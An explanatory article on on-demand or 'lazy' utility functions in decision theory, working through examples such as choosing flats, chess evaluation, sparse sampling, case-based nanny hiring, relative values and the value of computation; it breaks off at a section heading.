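# On-demand utility functions: estimating only the values a decision needs

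## What is an on-demand utility function?

An on-demand utility function is a procedure for estimating how much an agent values its options, run when the agent has to choose among them. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences bear on choice, usually assumes a utility function that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent then takes the option that does best by those numbers. No real agent has the memory to hold so many numbers or the time to work them out. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) named the alternative an "on-demand, or lazy, utility function".

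### A choice between two flats

In his decision theory notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a tenant choosing between two flats. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger and in the suburbs, and costs £600. The tenant scores each flat on the three things that matter to them and adds up the scores.

| | Flat A | Flat B |
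|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| Utility | −2 | 0 |

Flat B has the higher total, so it wins. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so adding ten to both totals or doubling them would not change the choice.

So far the tenant knows exactly what each flat will be like. When an agent is unsure, decision theory uses probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into three components: a utility function over consequences, a probability function over events, and a rule that values each act at its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the railway line that serves flat B might close, and that without trains the flat would have a utility of −6. If the tenant puts the chance of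 closure at one in four, the expected utility of flat B is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5, still better than the −2 of flat A. At even odds it falls to −3, and flat A is better. The two flats are equal when the chance is one in three, so a tenant who is confident that it is well below that can choose flat B without estimating it exactly.

The standard theory also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Some comparisons are easy, and almost anyone would rather pay £500 for 60 square metres than £499 for five. But completeness covers every pair, including flats in cities the tenant will never visit and lives the tenant will never be able to lead. Likewise, a complete utility function has a value for every possible world or option. Few people could write down much of theirs. LessWrong's *Utility Functions*, a reference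 page on a forum with a good deal of informal decision theory, says that even people with a strong interest in the concept struggle to work out their own.

Intrinsic utility is the value of what an agent cares about for its own sake. Derived utility is the value of an action or situation in view of what the agent expects it to lead to. The tenant example assumes that the tenant cares about location, size and cost for their own sake, but people want most things for what they lead to. In Schwarz's illustration, someone looks for a hammer because they want to hang a picture and believe that a hammer will help. People usually want to be rid of a headache for its own sake.

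Derived utilities follow from intrinsic ones by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey found in the 1960s. Take any proposition A, and divide the possibilities into cases S₁ to Sₙ, exactly one of which must hold. Then

U(A) = U(A and S₁) × P(S₁ given A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) × P(Sₙ given A).

Schwarz applies the rule to an agent who cares only about freedom from pain and the admiration of others. The intrinsic utilities are 5 for being admired without pain, 1 for being admired in pain, 0 for neither pain nor admiration, and −5 for pain without admiration. The utility of being in pain also depends on how likely the agent thinks admiration is when in pain. If the agent puts that chance at 10 per cent, the utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. If the agent later puts it at 90 per cent, perhaps after joining a circle that reveres suffering, the utility rises to 0.4, even though the agent's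 basic desires haven't changed.

### Precomputed and on-demand

Gooen posted *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions* to LessWrong on 9 March 2024. QURI wants to write utility functions as computer programs and use them directly in decisions. Gooen had found that people inside and outside the institute meant quite different things by "utility function", and his essay sorts these meanings along several axes.

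One axis is close to the distinction between intrinsic and derived utility, though he prefers the words "terminal" and "proximal". His toy terminal function assigns 5 to a unit of one's own happiness, 3 to a unit of a family member's happiness, and 1 to a unit of interestingness in the universe. His toy proximal function has entries such as 5 for gaining a dollar, −30 for an average headache, and 10 for seeing a family member smile. The terminal function could stay at these three entries, but the proximal one could grow forever because countless actions and situations might affect somebody's happiness.

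Utility functions also differ in when the agent calculates the values. An agent precomputes a utility if it calculates and stores the value before the decision that requires it arises. An on-demand function supplies the value at the time of the decision. To argue for on-demand functions, Gooen observes that outside toy examples and narrow domains, neither people nor computers precompute utilities over all possible worlds or actions. He argues that they do not need to, because an agent meets only a tiny subset of the decisions it could conceivably meet, and when one comes up, there is often time to calculate or to apply a heuristic that does a similar job. The agent needs only a procedure that gives decent estimates for the decisions it will actually encounter.

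Gooen makes this argument in one paragraph and is open about its limits. He labels the essay "Early" and explains that his categories come mostly from experience and reflection, not from existing literature. The first premise is hard to dispute. The claim about a tiny subset is also true, but it can mislead, because a small share of an enormous number may still be enormous. Schwarz points out that somebody walking to the shop for soap could at any moment turn round, break into a run, check their shoelaces, start humming the national anthem or do millions of other such things. Anyone who used an on-demand function to score each of them would never reach the shop. So the procedure needs some way of ignoring most of the available options, which the phrase "decisions the agent will encounter" leaves out. (Expected utility theory prescribes which act to choose, not the calculation behind it.)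 The premise about time is the most conditional of the three. Gooen himself qualifies it with "often", and he does not have in mind cases like a driver whose brakes have failed.

One commenter on the essay suspected that human preferences do not naturally take the form of a utility function, and that an estimated function therefore hides the process that produces people's choices. Describing a change in preferences as a change in someone's utility function would then be like reporting that a body's centre of mass had moved without mentioning the body. Gooen accepted this description but thought it mattered less. He replied that an estimator can allow for the error by adding uncertainty, and that no other available method is as precise, certainly not the usual one of guessing what is good for other people. His reply defends estimated utilities as a tool, but leaves open whether they resemble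 anything in the mind of the person whose values are being estimated.

### Lazy evaluation

The word "lazy" comes from programming. Under lazy evaluation, a computer postpones a computation until another part of the program uses the result. For example, a programmer can define a list of all the square numbers. A computer that tried to work out the whole list at once would never finish, because the list is infinite. With lazy evaluation, the computer stores the definition, and when a later line of the program uses the tenth entry, it computes only that entry, 100.

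In lazy evaluation, the computer usually also stores each value it calculates, so the next line that uses the tenth square gets the stored 100 without a fresh calculation. This is called caching. It uses memory to save time, and it is safe when the same input always gives the same output, as it does with squares.

Both halves apply to the tenant too. Tenants don't score every flat in the country before looking for one. They score flat A on the day they see it, and if it turns up again on another agent's list they remember the score. Caching is riskier for the tenant than for the computer, though, because derived utilities depend on beliefs, and beliefs change. In Schwarz's example, someone hopes for an invitation to a party, hears that Bob is coming and stops hoping, then hears about the free beer and hopes again. Their basic desires may have been the same throughout, but a value for the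 party stored at any point would have been wrong after the next piece of news.

A deeper difference is that an agent with limited time gets an estimate, which depends on how long the agent spends on it. This is why on-demand utilities raise questions that lazy programs do not. Laziness in a program affects only when the computer finds a value. The tenth square is 100 whenever the computer works it out, and the program does not have to decide how hard to try, because it runs the calculation until it is done. The tenant may score flat B differently in the doorway than after a week of asking the neighbours about noise, even when following the same procedure.

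Gooen uses a separate axis for this, levels of deliberation. Level 0 is the utility function somebody would give from momentary intuition. Each higher level n is the one they would give after 10^n hours of work by strong researchers on their values, so level 3 takes a thousand hours. He does not insist on this scale, which is inconsistent at level 0, since ten to the power of zero is a full hour and not a moment. His firmer claim is that, from the agent's own standpoint, the quick estimate should already approximate the slow one, because an agent who reasons well about evidence does not expect further evidence to move its opinion in any particular direction. If the tenant is fairly sure that a week of enquiries would lower the score of flat B, the tenant should lower it now. The enquiries are still useful, since the tenant cannot tell beforehand which way they will change the score.

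The analogy may be weaker than this suggests, because more hours of deliberation may not bring the estimate closer to an exact value. A commenter on the essay, drawing on work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, objected that different ways of deliberating might lead the same person to very different values and never converge. Gooen agreed that they might. If so, at least some options have no equivalent of the number 100, and "estimate" is not quite the right word for what the procedure returns.

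### How few numbers can an agent store?

Schwarz examines whether a complete utility function could be stored compactly. He imagines a robot whose designers want it to have a probability and a utility for everything that can be built from fifty logically independent propositions, a number he calls "absurdly small". Storing fifty utilities isn't enough, because the utility of two propositions together does not in general follow from their separate utilities. For example, a tenant may find a suburban flat poor and a car a nuisance, but be very happy with a suburban flat and a car together. Without further assumptions, the designers have to store a utility for every complete way of making the fifty propositions true or false. There are 2⁵⁰ (1,125,899,906,842,624) of these possible worlds, and the probabilities take up as much space again.

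Two assumptions shrink the utility half of the database. The first is that the robot is indifferent to most of what happens. If only 20 of the 50 propositions matter to it, worlds that agree on those 20 are equally good. The designers then need one value for each combination of truth values of the 20, which is 2²⁰ values, or a little over a million.

The second assumption, separability, is that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of parts that can be judged independently. The robot then needs two numbers for each proposition it cares about, one for when it is true and one for when it is false, so 20 propositions take 40 numbers. To value any of the million combinations, the robot adds the 20 numbers that apply.

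The tenant's table already relied on separability, because summing works only if each part makes its own contribution. In Schwarz's second version of the table, the tenant adds two lines, "short commute" and "can get up later", each worth +1 for flat A, with −1 for each matching drawback of flat B. Flat A now totals 0 and flat B −2, which reverses the verdict. The new lines describe real advantages, but the tenant had already counted them under location.

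Independence can be stated exactly as a condition on preferences. Preferences are weakly separable if a comparison between options that differ in one attribute never depends on the others. A tenant who always prefers the cheaper of two flats with the same size and location meets this condition for cost. Preferences are strongly separable if the same holds for options that differ in several attributes at once. Suppose the tenant prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 square metres at the beach when both flats cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. This violates strong separability because the ranking depends on the rent, which is the same within each pair. The two comparisons do not by themselves violate weak separability. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that if preferences are complete and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to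 C) and at least three attributes matter, a sum of separate scores can represent them if and only if they are strongly separable. Infinite sets of options require a further technical condition.

Because of separability, the robot's 40 numbers and the instruction to add them define an intrinsic utility for every one of the million combinations, although nobody has worked out all the sums. The function is complete, and the robot computes it on demand, one combination at a time and without error. If an agent needed only intrinsic utility, there would be little more to explain.

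But a choice depends on derived utility, which depends on what each action will lead to. Schwarz considers an agent whose surroundings can be in any of 100 states at each moment. Looking only ten moments ahead, it faces 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible histories. If the value of a history is a sum over its moments, with later moments discounted at a constant rate, the agent can store its intrinsic utilities as 101 numbers, one for each state and one for the discount rate. Computer scientists usually also assume that each state depends only on the one before, which reduces the number of probabilities the agent needs. Even then, he reports, finding the action with the highest expected utility is generally not tractable, meaning that no known method does it in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

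Chess is an extreme example of this gap. A player who cares only about the result has three intrinsic utilities, say 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Chance plays no part, and both players see the whole board. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Every position therefore has a definite value, fixed by the rules and those three utilities. Schwarz observes that two ideal reasoners would agree to a draw before the first move, or one of them would resign.

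To find the value of a position, a player works back from the ends of games. The position's value to White is that of the best next position for White if it is White's turn, and of the worst if it is Black's. Suppose White has two possible moves and Black's reply will end the game. After the first move, Black can choose between a draw and a loss and will take the draw, so the move is worth ½ to White. After the second, the first reply White examines is a win for Black, so the move is worth 0 whatever the other replies are. White can choose the first move without computing the values of those other replies.

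This kind of lazy evaluation saves computation without losing accuracy, but it doesn't save nearly enough. With thirty legal moves at each turn, a search eight turns deep covers about 656 billion lines of play, and most of them won't have reached a result. A player with limited time has to stop searching long before any checkmate and use a guess in place of the exact value of 1, ½ or 0.

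## How can an agent estimate utilities at the moment of choice?

A chess player can estimate a position's value with a formula instead of calculating it exactly. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described how a computer could look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions by counting pieces and a few other features. When outcomes depend on chance, an agent can sample possible futures. If it has no model of the future, it can use the results of similar past choices. Sometimes it can estimate only the difference between the options' utilities, without estimating each one.

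### Looking a few moves ahead

Shannon first set aside two ways of playing chess perfectly. The first was to work back from the ends of all possible games. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and there are about 10¹²⁰ possible 40-move games. A computer that examined one game every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The second was to use a precomputed dictionary of the correct move for every position, which would need around 10⁴³ entries.

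His alternative was a formula that scores a position from White's side. White gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, loses half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. Black's points are calculated the same way and subtracted from White's. A king is worth 200, more than everything else together, so no other gain can make up for losing it. If White is a rook up and two pawns down, with one more weak pawn than Black and ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5.

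The formula relies on separability, since it adds up features that a player can judge one at a time. Shannon knew this was only roughly right. He thought particular positions could probably contradict any such principle of chess, and he offered the formula only as an illustration.

The computer chooses a move by working back from the last positions it reaches, using their scores in place of the results of finished games. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. The procedure extends to any depth and assumes that Black is trying to lower the same score that White is trying to raise.

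The formula can fail badly if the search stops at the wrong moment. Suppose White's last move in the search captures Black's queen, and Black can recapture on the next turn. The formula gives White nine extra points that will be gone one move later. Shannon concluded that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions, so he proposed a second function to test whether a position is quiet. The computer would follow each line for at least two moves, then continue until no piece was under an obvious threat, up to perhaps ten moves. This corrects the error for queen exchanges, but the score still won't reflect a loss that begins slowly and ends beyond the last position searched.

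A search to a fixed depth is also slow. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, and evaluating them at a microsecond each would take over 16 minutes. Shannon therefore wanted a third function to pick out the moves worth exploring, such as checks and captures. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 16 lines of play and only 44 positions. The person walking to the shop for soap needs the same kind of screening to ignore the option of humming the national anthem. But a crude screen may discard the best move before the search begins because the move looks terrible. For example, a player who gives up a piece may win the game because the opponent cannot safely take it.

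A chess position has only three possible exact values, but the scoring formula produces an almost continuous range. Shannon thought this was appropriate, because a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a player who is a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. With perfect play, both positions could be wins. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how well a fallible player is likely to do from a position, which is more useful to such a player than the exact value.

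### Sampling possible futures

Chess involves neither chance nor hidden information. Hidden information requires other kinds of search. Chance can make even one step of look-ahead impractical, because a single action may lead to any of a million situations. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an agent can consider a small random sample of these situations instead.

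A Markov decision process is a problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action the agent takes. Each action brings a reward, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait. The agent needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state, but it does not need a table of probabilities. To estimate the value of a state s with h steps to go, the agent proceeds as follows.

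1. For each action a, run the simulator C times from s. This gives the reward R(s, a) and C sampled next states.
2. Estimate the value of each sampled state with h − 1 steps to go, using this same procedure. With no steps to go, the value is 0.
3. For each action, average the C values, multiply by γ and add R(s, a).
4. Return the highest of these totals.

In symbols, the estimate is

V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × (1/C) × Σ V_{h−1}(s′) ],

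where the sum runs over the C sampled states s′. The agent does this for the state it is in, takes the action with the highest total, and starts again from wherever it ends up.

Suppose there are two actions and each can lead to any of 100 states. A full tree of possibilities ten steps deep has 200¹⁰ branches, or about 10²³. With three samples per action, the sparse tree has 6¹⁰ branches, or about 60 million. The sparse tree would stay the same size even if each action could lead to a million states.

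The number of possible states does not affect the accuracy of the estimate, because the agent needs only an average. The accuracy of a sample average depends on how many samples there are and how widely the values vary. Even three hundred samples would describe a distribution over a million states very badly, but the agent does not need to know the whole distribution. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Kearns and colleagues prove that the chance of a sampling error larger than λ is at most e^(−λ²C/V²), where V is the largest value any state could have.

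The estimates at one level go into the averages at the level above, so errors could build up on the way to the top, but discounting limits them. If the estimates at one level are off by at most α, those at the level above are off by at most γ(λ + α), so the accumulated sampling error stays below λ/(1 − γ) however deep the tree is.

With k actions, each further step multiplies the size of the tree by kC, so the running time grows as (kC)^H, where H is the number of steps. In the example, going from ten steps to twenty takes the tree from 60 million branches to nearly four million billion. The number of samples needed for a guarantee makes the tree far larger. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no state can be worth more than 10. To guarantee behaviour whose value is within 1 of the best possible, the formulas from Kearns and colleagues require 79 steps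 and about 55 billion samples per action at every node, for a running time of more than 10⁸⁷⁰. The theorem shows that running time need not depend on the number of states, but nobody could run the algorithm with those settings.

The agent can reduce the computation in several ways. Discounting makes distant estimates matter less, so the agent can take fewer samples deeper in the tree, and one such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. If the same state appears twice at one level, the agent can cache its value. It can also use a rough evaluation at the ends of the branches instead of 0, as chess programs do. If the agent does not know in advance how accurate it needs to be, it can keep enlarging the tree until the value of computation (the expected improvement in the choice minus the utility lost by reasoning for longer) is no longer positive.

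None of these methods removes the exponential growth, and Kearns and colleagues prove that no method can in general. Suppose an agent faces a series of left-or-right forks. After H forks it reaches one of 2^H end points, only one of which, picked at random, holds a reward. The simulator returns 0 everywhere else, so the search has no information about which direction is right until it happens to hit the reward. With 30 forks there are over a billion end points, and any algorithm that relies on the simulator alone must try a good share of them. Real problems are often easier. Small rewards along the way, or a rough evaluation that rises as the agent gets closer, can guide the search.

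An agent that picks C to suit the time available risks missing rare events. Ten samples will miss an event with a probability of one in a hundred about 90 per cent of the time. This hardly matters if the event is a slightly higher gas bill, but if it is a fire, the estimated utility will usually be too high and occasionally far too low. The guarantee covers such cases by requiring more samples when the stakes are larger (at a fixed error λ, doubling V more than quadruples C), but an agent that takes fewer samples to save time loses this protection. The method also depends on the simulator being right, since more samples only bring the estimates closer to the averages of the simulated world.

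### Judging by similar cases

Often an agent has no simulator. In their book *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler give the example of a couple hiring a nanny. The couple cannot simulate each candidate a thousand times, and they would struggle even to list what might happen. To apply expected utility theory in its standard form, they would need a set of "states of the world", each specifying exactly how every candidate would perform in every respect, from honesty to tidiness. People ask for references instead.

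Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) turned this into a decision rule. A case consists of a problem q that somebody faced, the act a they chose and the result r. The agent has a memory M of cases, including other people's. A similarity function s(p, q) between 0 and 1 measures how much the old problem q resembles the present problem p, and a function u(r) gives the utility of the result. The value of an act is

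U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r),

summed over the remembered cases in which somebody chose a. The agent picks the act with the highest sum. Suppose the couple is choosing between Ruth and Ines and has three references.

| Past employer | Nanny | Similarity | Utility of result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, same street | Ruth | 0.8 | +5 | +4.0 |
| Two schoolchildren, same town | Ruth | 0.5 | −4 | −2.0 |
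| Toddler, remote farm | Ines | 0.4 | +8 | +3.2 |

Ruth scores 2.0 and Ines 3.2, so the couple hires Ines. The calculation takes three multiplications and uses no probabilities, and the couple does not have to imagine or value results that have never occurred. Only cases that come to mind count. The book gives the example of a voter who would agree, if asked, that the Korean War resembled the war in Bosnia, but who would never have thought of it himself, so for him the similarity is effectively zero.

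Oddly, adding the same amount to every utility can change the choice this rule makes. If the couple adds 10 to the utility of every result, Ruth's sum becomes 0.8 × 15 + 0.5 × 6 = 15, Ines's becomes 0.4 × 18 = 7.2, and the couple hires Ruth instead. Adding 10 to both flats' totals didn't affect that choice, but adding 10 to every result matters here because Ruth has two cases and Ines has one. So the zero point in this theory separates results the agent would like to repeat from those it would rather avoid, and Gilboa and Schmeidler relate it to the idea of an aspiration level.

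Adding up cases can also favour quantity over quality. A nanny with five lukewarm references, each with a similarity of 0.9 and a utility of +1, scores 4.5, more than either Ruth or Ines.

A more serious problem is that the agent may stop looking too early. Someone new to a town eats at a restaurant and gets a utility of 1. The next evening that restaurant scores 1, and every restaurant they haven't tried scores 0, the value of an empty sum. They go back, its score rises to 2, and they never try the place next door, which would have given them 10. If the first dinner had been worth −1, they would have tried somewhere else the next evening. *Case-Based Optimization* makes the general point that an agent following the rule may be satisfied with an act and never maximise utility, even when the same problem recurs.

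Because untried acts are given a value of zero, a nanny with no references ranks above anyone whose references add up to a negative number. Similarly, a buyer would be exactly as willing to take a house in a neighbourhood she knows well as one in a neighbourhood she has never seen. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Act Similarity in CBDT*, regard this default of zero as "not very plausible". They propose measuring similarity between acts as well as between problems, so that experience of one house on a street helps in judging another.

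The choice then depends on the similarity judgements, which the theory takes as given. The book describes the debate over whether President Clinton should send troops to Bosnia. Supporters cited the Gulf War, a local conflict after the Cold War that had gone well. Opponents cited Vietnam, which had also begun with talk of peacekeeping. If the Gulf War has a utility of +6 and Vietnam −8, sending troops gets a positive score only when the similarity to the Gulf War is more than a third greater than the similarity to Vietnam. Two people could agree on both utilities and still reach opposite conclusions because they judge the similarities differently, and the formula provides no way to resolve that disagreement.

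### Estimating only the difference

The methods above give each option its own utility, but a choice between two options depends only on which utility is higher. Subtracting flat B's values from flat A's line by line gives +4 for location, −4 for size and −2 for cost, so the difference is −2 and flat B is better. If both flats have the same landlord and kind of boiler, the tenant doesn't need to know how much a good landlord or a new boiler is worth, because these cancel. If only noise is left to estimate, and it could shift the difference by at most 1 either way, the tenant can stop, because flat B will still be better.

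Cancelling also removes shared uncertainty. A tenant moving to a new city may have no idea how happy they will be there, which makes the utility of both flats very uncertain. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, the last term, measures how far the two utilities move together. Suppose each utility has a standard deviation of 10. If they were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 14, and comparing them would be hopeless. With a correlation of 0.99, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the city, it falls to 1.4.

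The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's relative value functions are built on this observation. For any two items, the function returns a probability distribution for how many times more valuable one is than the other. A reader commenting on Ozzie Gooen's post *Relative Value Functions* imagined a table with the same two conferences and two forum posts along each side, where each cell gives the value of one item in units of another, with an 80 per cent confidence interval. The usual approach would convert all four into a common unit. Suppose each conference is worth anything from 1 to 100 of these units, but one is clearly between 1.2 and 1.8 times as valuable as the other because they are so alike. Someone who records only the two separate ranges loses the information about this ratio, and could not rule out that the better conference is worth a hundredth of the other.

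A thousand items have 499,500 pairs, so nobody would fill in such a matrix by hand. Gooen proposes writing the function as a program, for instance in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates. The program can then compute a cell when somebody asks for it. Gooen describes the format as well suited to "estimating large utility functions", but warns that it takes specialised knowledge and new software.

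Unlike differences, ratios need a fixed zero. Flat A scored −2 and flat B scored 0, so it makes no sense to ask how many times better B is. For a charity's projects, "nothing happens" is a natural zero, but flats and jobs may not have one, and then only the difference is meaningful.

Differences are also enough for some computer agents that learn by trial and error. These agents usually learn a value for each state, but *Relative Value Learning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, describes a way to learn the differences in value between pairs of states directly. It reports results competitive with the usual method on a standard set of Atari video games. This suggests that an agent can give up absolute values with little loss in performance, but it doesn't suggest a large improvement.

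Commenters on the forum where Gooen posts have argued about whether people do something similar. One, a software developer, maintained that nobody values a whole future world. He said people follow two possible futures side by side, ignore whatever is the same in both, and stop when they are sure enough which is better. He also thought this was fairer, because someone who thinks of ten consequences of one option and three of the other will get totals that aren't comparable, whereas listing pros and cons side by side keeps the effort even. His opponent replied that a relative utility is hard to store and compare with other courses of action later, and doubted that the effort saved was worth it. This is a small problem for a single decision among ten flats, because the tenant can compare each new flat with the best so far, which takes nine comparisons. It matters more when a new flat comes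 up next year and the old favourite is no longer on the market.

Cancelling goes wrong when the shared part interacts with the parts that differ. Suppose the tenant owns a car and will keep it whichever flat they take.

| | Central flat | Suburban flat |
|---|---|---|
| Without a car | 3 | 1 |
| With a car | 2 | 6 |

The tenant can't leave the car out of the comparison, even though it is common to both options. Without the car, the central flat is ahead by 2, but with it the suburban flat is ahead by 4, because the central flat has nowhere to park and the suburban flat is far from the shops. Dropping shared components relies on separability, which fails here. The rule for stopping early can fail too, because it requires a limit on how much the unexamined parts could matter. Without that limit, the estimated difference can have a clear sign and still be wrong, as when a chess player stops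 calculating just after capturing a queen and misses the recapture.

### Postponing work without approximating

Madsen and Jensen (1999), in *Lazy Evaluation of Symmetric Bayesian Decision Problems*, apply lazy evaluation, in the programmer's sense, to decisions with no loss of accuracy. Their problems consist of a series of decisions, chance events with known probabilities and a utility function that is a sum of parts. They keep the tables of probabilities separate and combine them only when a calculation requires it, whereas Hugin, the older method they compare with, multiplies the tables together at the start.

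The delay often makes work unnecessary. The probabilities of all the outcomes of an event add up to 1, so a computer that has not yet added them can skip the sum. If a formula divides by a number and later multiplies by the same number, a computer that puts off the division can skip both steps. In one example with only two-valued variables, Madsen and Jensen count 161 arithmetic operations for their method and 575 for Hugin. In a smaller example, they count 21 for theirs and 25 for another method. To prove that the procedure still finds the best strategy, they say only that it is "just a change of representation". These counts come from a few worked examples, so they do not show how much time the method saves on typical problems. The method also still has to solve each problem exactly.

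### The difficulty of a single decision

Gooen argued for on-demand utilities on the grounds that an agent faces only a tiny subset of the decisions it could face. Valuing options on demand therefore cuts the number of problems to solve, but each remaining problem may be as hard as before. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that many of these problems are too hard for anyone to solve exactly. They criticise the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, in which a rational agent has complete preferences and acts as if it maximised expected utility.

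Bossaerts and colleagues consider two ways an agent might come by its preferences. If it has them before the decision ("offline"), it needs somewhere to store them. If it constructs them during the decision ("online"), it is unclear why it would rank all the options it is not going to choose. They give the example of a shopper who can buy any combination of ten goods. There are 1,024 combinations, and they say that ranking them could take over 102 million comparisons. That number is too high, because it is the number of ways to rank ten things with ties allowed. The 1,024 combinations form only 523,776 pairs, and an efficient sorting method needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons. A shopper who wants only the best combination needs 1,023. But the number of combinations doubles with each added good and passes a trillion at 40 goods, so looking only for the best combination on demand lets the shopper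 handle only a few more goods than ranking them all would.

The main example is the knapsack problem, in which an agent packs the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. One instance has ten items and a limit of 265. The best choice is three items with values of 141, 74 and 160, which together weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. A simple "greedy" rule packs items in order of value per unit of weight. It selects five items worth 322 and then stops, because adding any other item would exceed the limit.

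The agent knows what every item is worth and can quickly add up the value of any bag, but finding the best bag is hard. It can easily compare two bags by their difference, though it still has to know which two to compare. Remembering bags that worked on other trips gives a quick answer, but that answer may not be close to the best. If the agent searches item by item, the number of branches doubles with each item unless it prunes some.

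Random sampling does badly too. Bossaerts and colleagues count 82 ways to fill the bag until nothing more fits, so listing them all takes 82 steps. If each random draw has a one in 82 chance of hitting the best bag, an agent needs about 245 draws to be 95 per cent sure of finding it. (They give 400, which is too high on that assumption, but sampling still takes more steps than listing.) Sampling worked for averages because many draws together give a good estimate of an average, but a draw that misses the best bag gives little information about which bag is best.

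The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Defenders of expected utility theory often reply that people only need to choose as if they maximised utility, whatever goes on in their heads. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that if someone's choices always matched the solutions of an intractable problem, that person would have solved it, so the problem would not be intractable.

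That answer is an objection to exact maximisation, but an on-demand agent needs only decent estimates. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that for many problems it is as hard to get provably close to the best solution as to find it. The knapsack problem is an exception. For any fixed margin, say 1 per cent, there are methods that get within that margin of the best value in polynomial time, and even the greedy rule got 86 per cent of the best value in the example above. Intractability also concerns the worst cases. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how hard everyday decisions are, although many of the real-world problems researchers have examined turned out to be complex.

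People are less likely to find the best solution to a knapsack problem when the problem is harder. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues report, participants had up to five minutes to solve knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items, and earned more the closer they came to the best solution. The researchers measured difficulty by how many items a solver has to place by trying every possibility before the greedy rule correctly fills in the rest. About 77 per cent of participants found the best solution when that number was zero, and about 7 per cent when it was four. These figures count only perfect answers, so they don't measure how much value people lost when their answers were imperfect. Participants typically began with choices that looked greedy, and many later switched to something more like a systematic search. They put more effort into harder problems but almost never used the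 full five minutes.

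## When should the agent stop estimating and choose?

The participants in the knapsack experiment stopped too soon if another minute of thought would have improved their choice by more than the minute was worth to them. An agent should stop when the value of computation, which is the improvement from further thought minus the value of the time it takes, is no longer positive. But estimating that value also takes thought, and a quick estimate can be badly wrong.

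### What a calculation is worth

Suppose someone has two job offers. Job A is worth 10 to them. Job B has a complicated pension, and they estimate that the job is worth 8. If they spend an evening working through the pension rules, they will learn that job B is worth either 4 or 12, with equal probability. If they decide now, they take job A and get 10. If they work through the rules first, they take job A if job B turns out to be worth 4 and job B if it turns out to be worth 12, so their expected result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11. The calculation is therefore worth doing if they value the evening at less than 1.

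The average of 4 and 12 is still 8, so the gain comes entirely from the chance to switch to job B. If the pension rules could only show that job B was worth 6 or 10, job B would at best equal job A, and the evening would be worth nothing.

To put this generally, let b stand for the agent's present beliefs and μᵢ(b) for the utility it expects from option i. If the agent will choose immediately after a computation C, the value of C is

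E[max over i of μᵢ(b′)] − max over i of μᵢ(b) − cost of C,

where b′ stands for the beliefs the agent will have once it knows the result. This is the one-step, or myopic, value of computation. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a fuller definition in 1991, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates. In their version the agent can go on computing after C for as long as that is worthwhile, and the cost of the later computations counts too. Stopping has a value of zero.

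There is a simple formula for the one-step value when a computation will shift one estimate by a normally distributed amount. The economists Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, give the expected improvement, before costs, as

σφ(x/σ) − |x|Φ(−|x|/σ),

where x is the gap between that option and the best of the others, σ is the standard deviation of the shift, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. The gap between the two jobs is 2. If σ is 4, the improvement is about 0.79, but if σ is 1 it is less than 0.01. A computation is therefore most useful when the leading options are close and the result could be surprising.

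The idea grew out of Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s on the value of information. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits James Matheson with applying it to computation in 1968. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Good later distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Eric Horvitz and others developed the idea in artificial intelligence in the 1980s, and Russell and Wefald used it to direct the search of a program that played the board game Othello.

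An agent using this approach needs probabilities for the results of its own calculations, and these can be wrong. If the person with the job offers mistakenly believes that the pension can change job B's score by only 2 points, they will not do the calculation that would correct this mistake.

### When waiting has a cost

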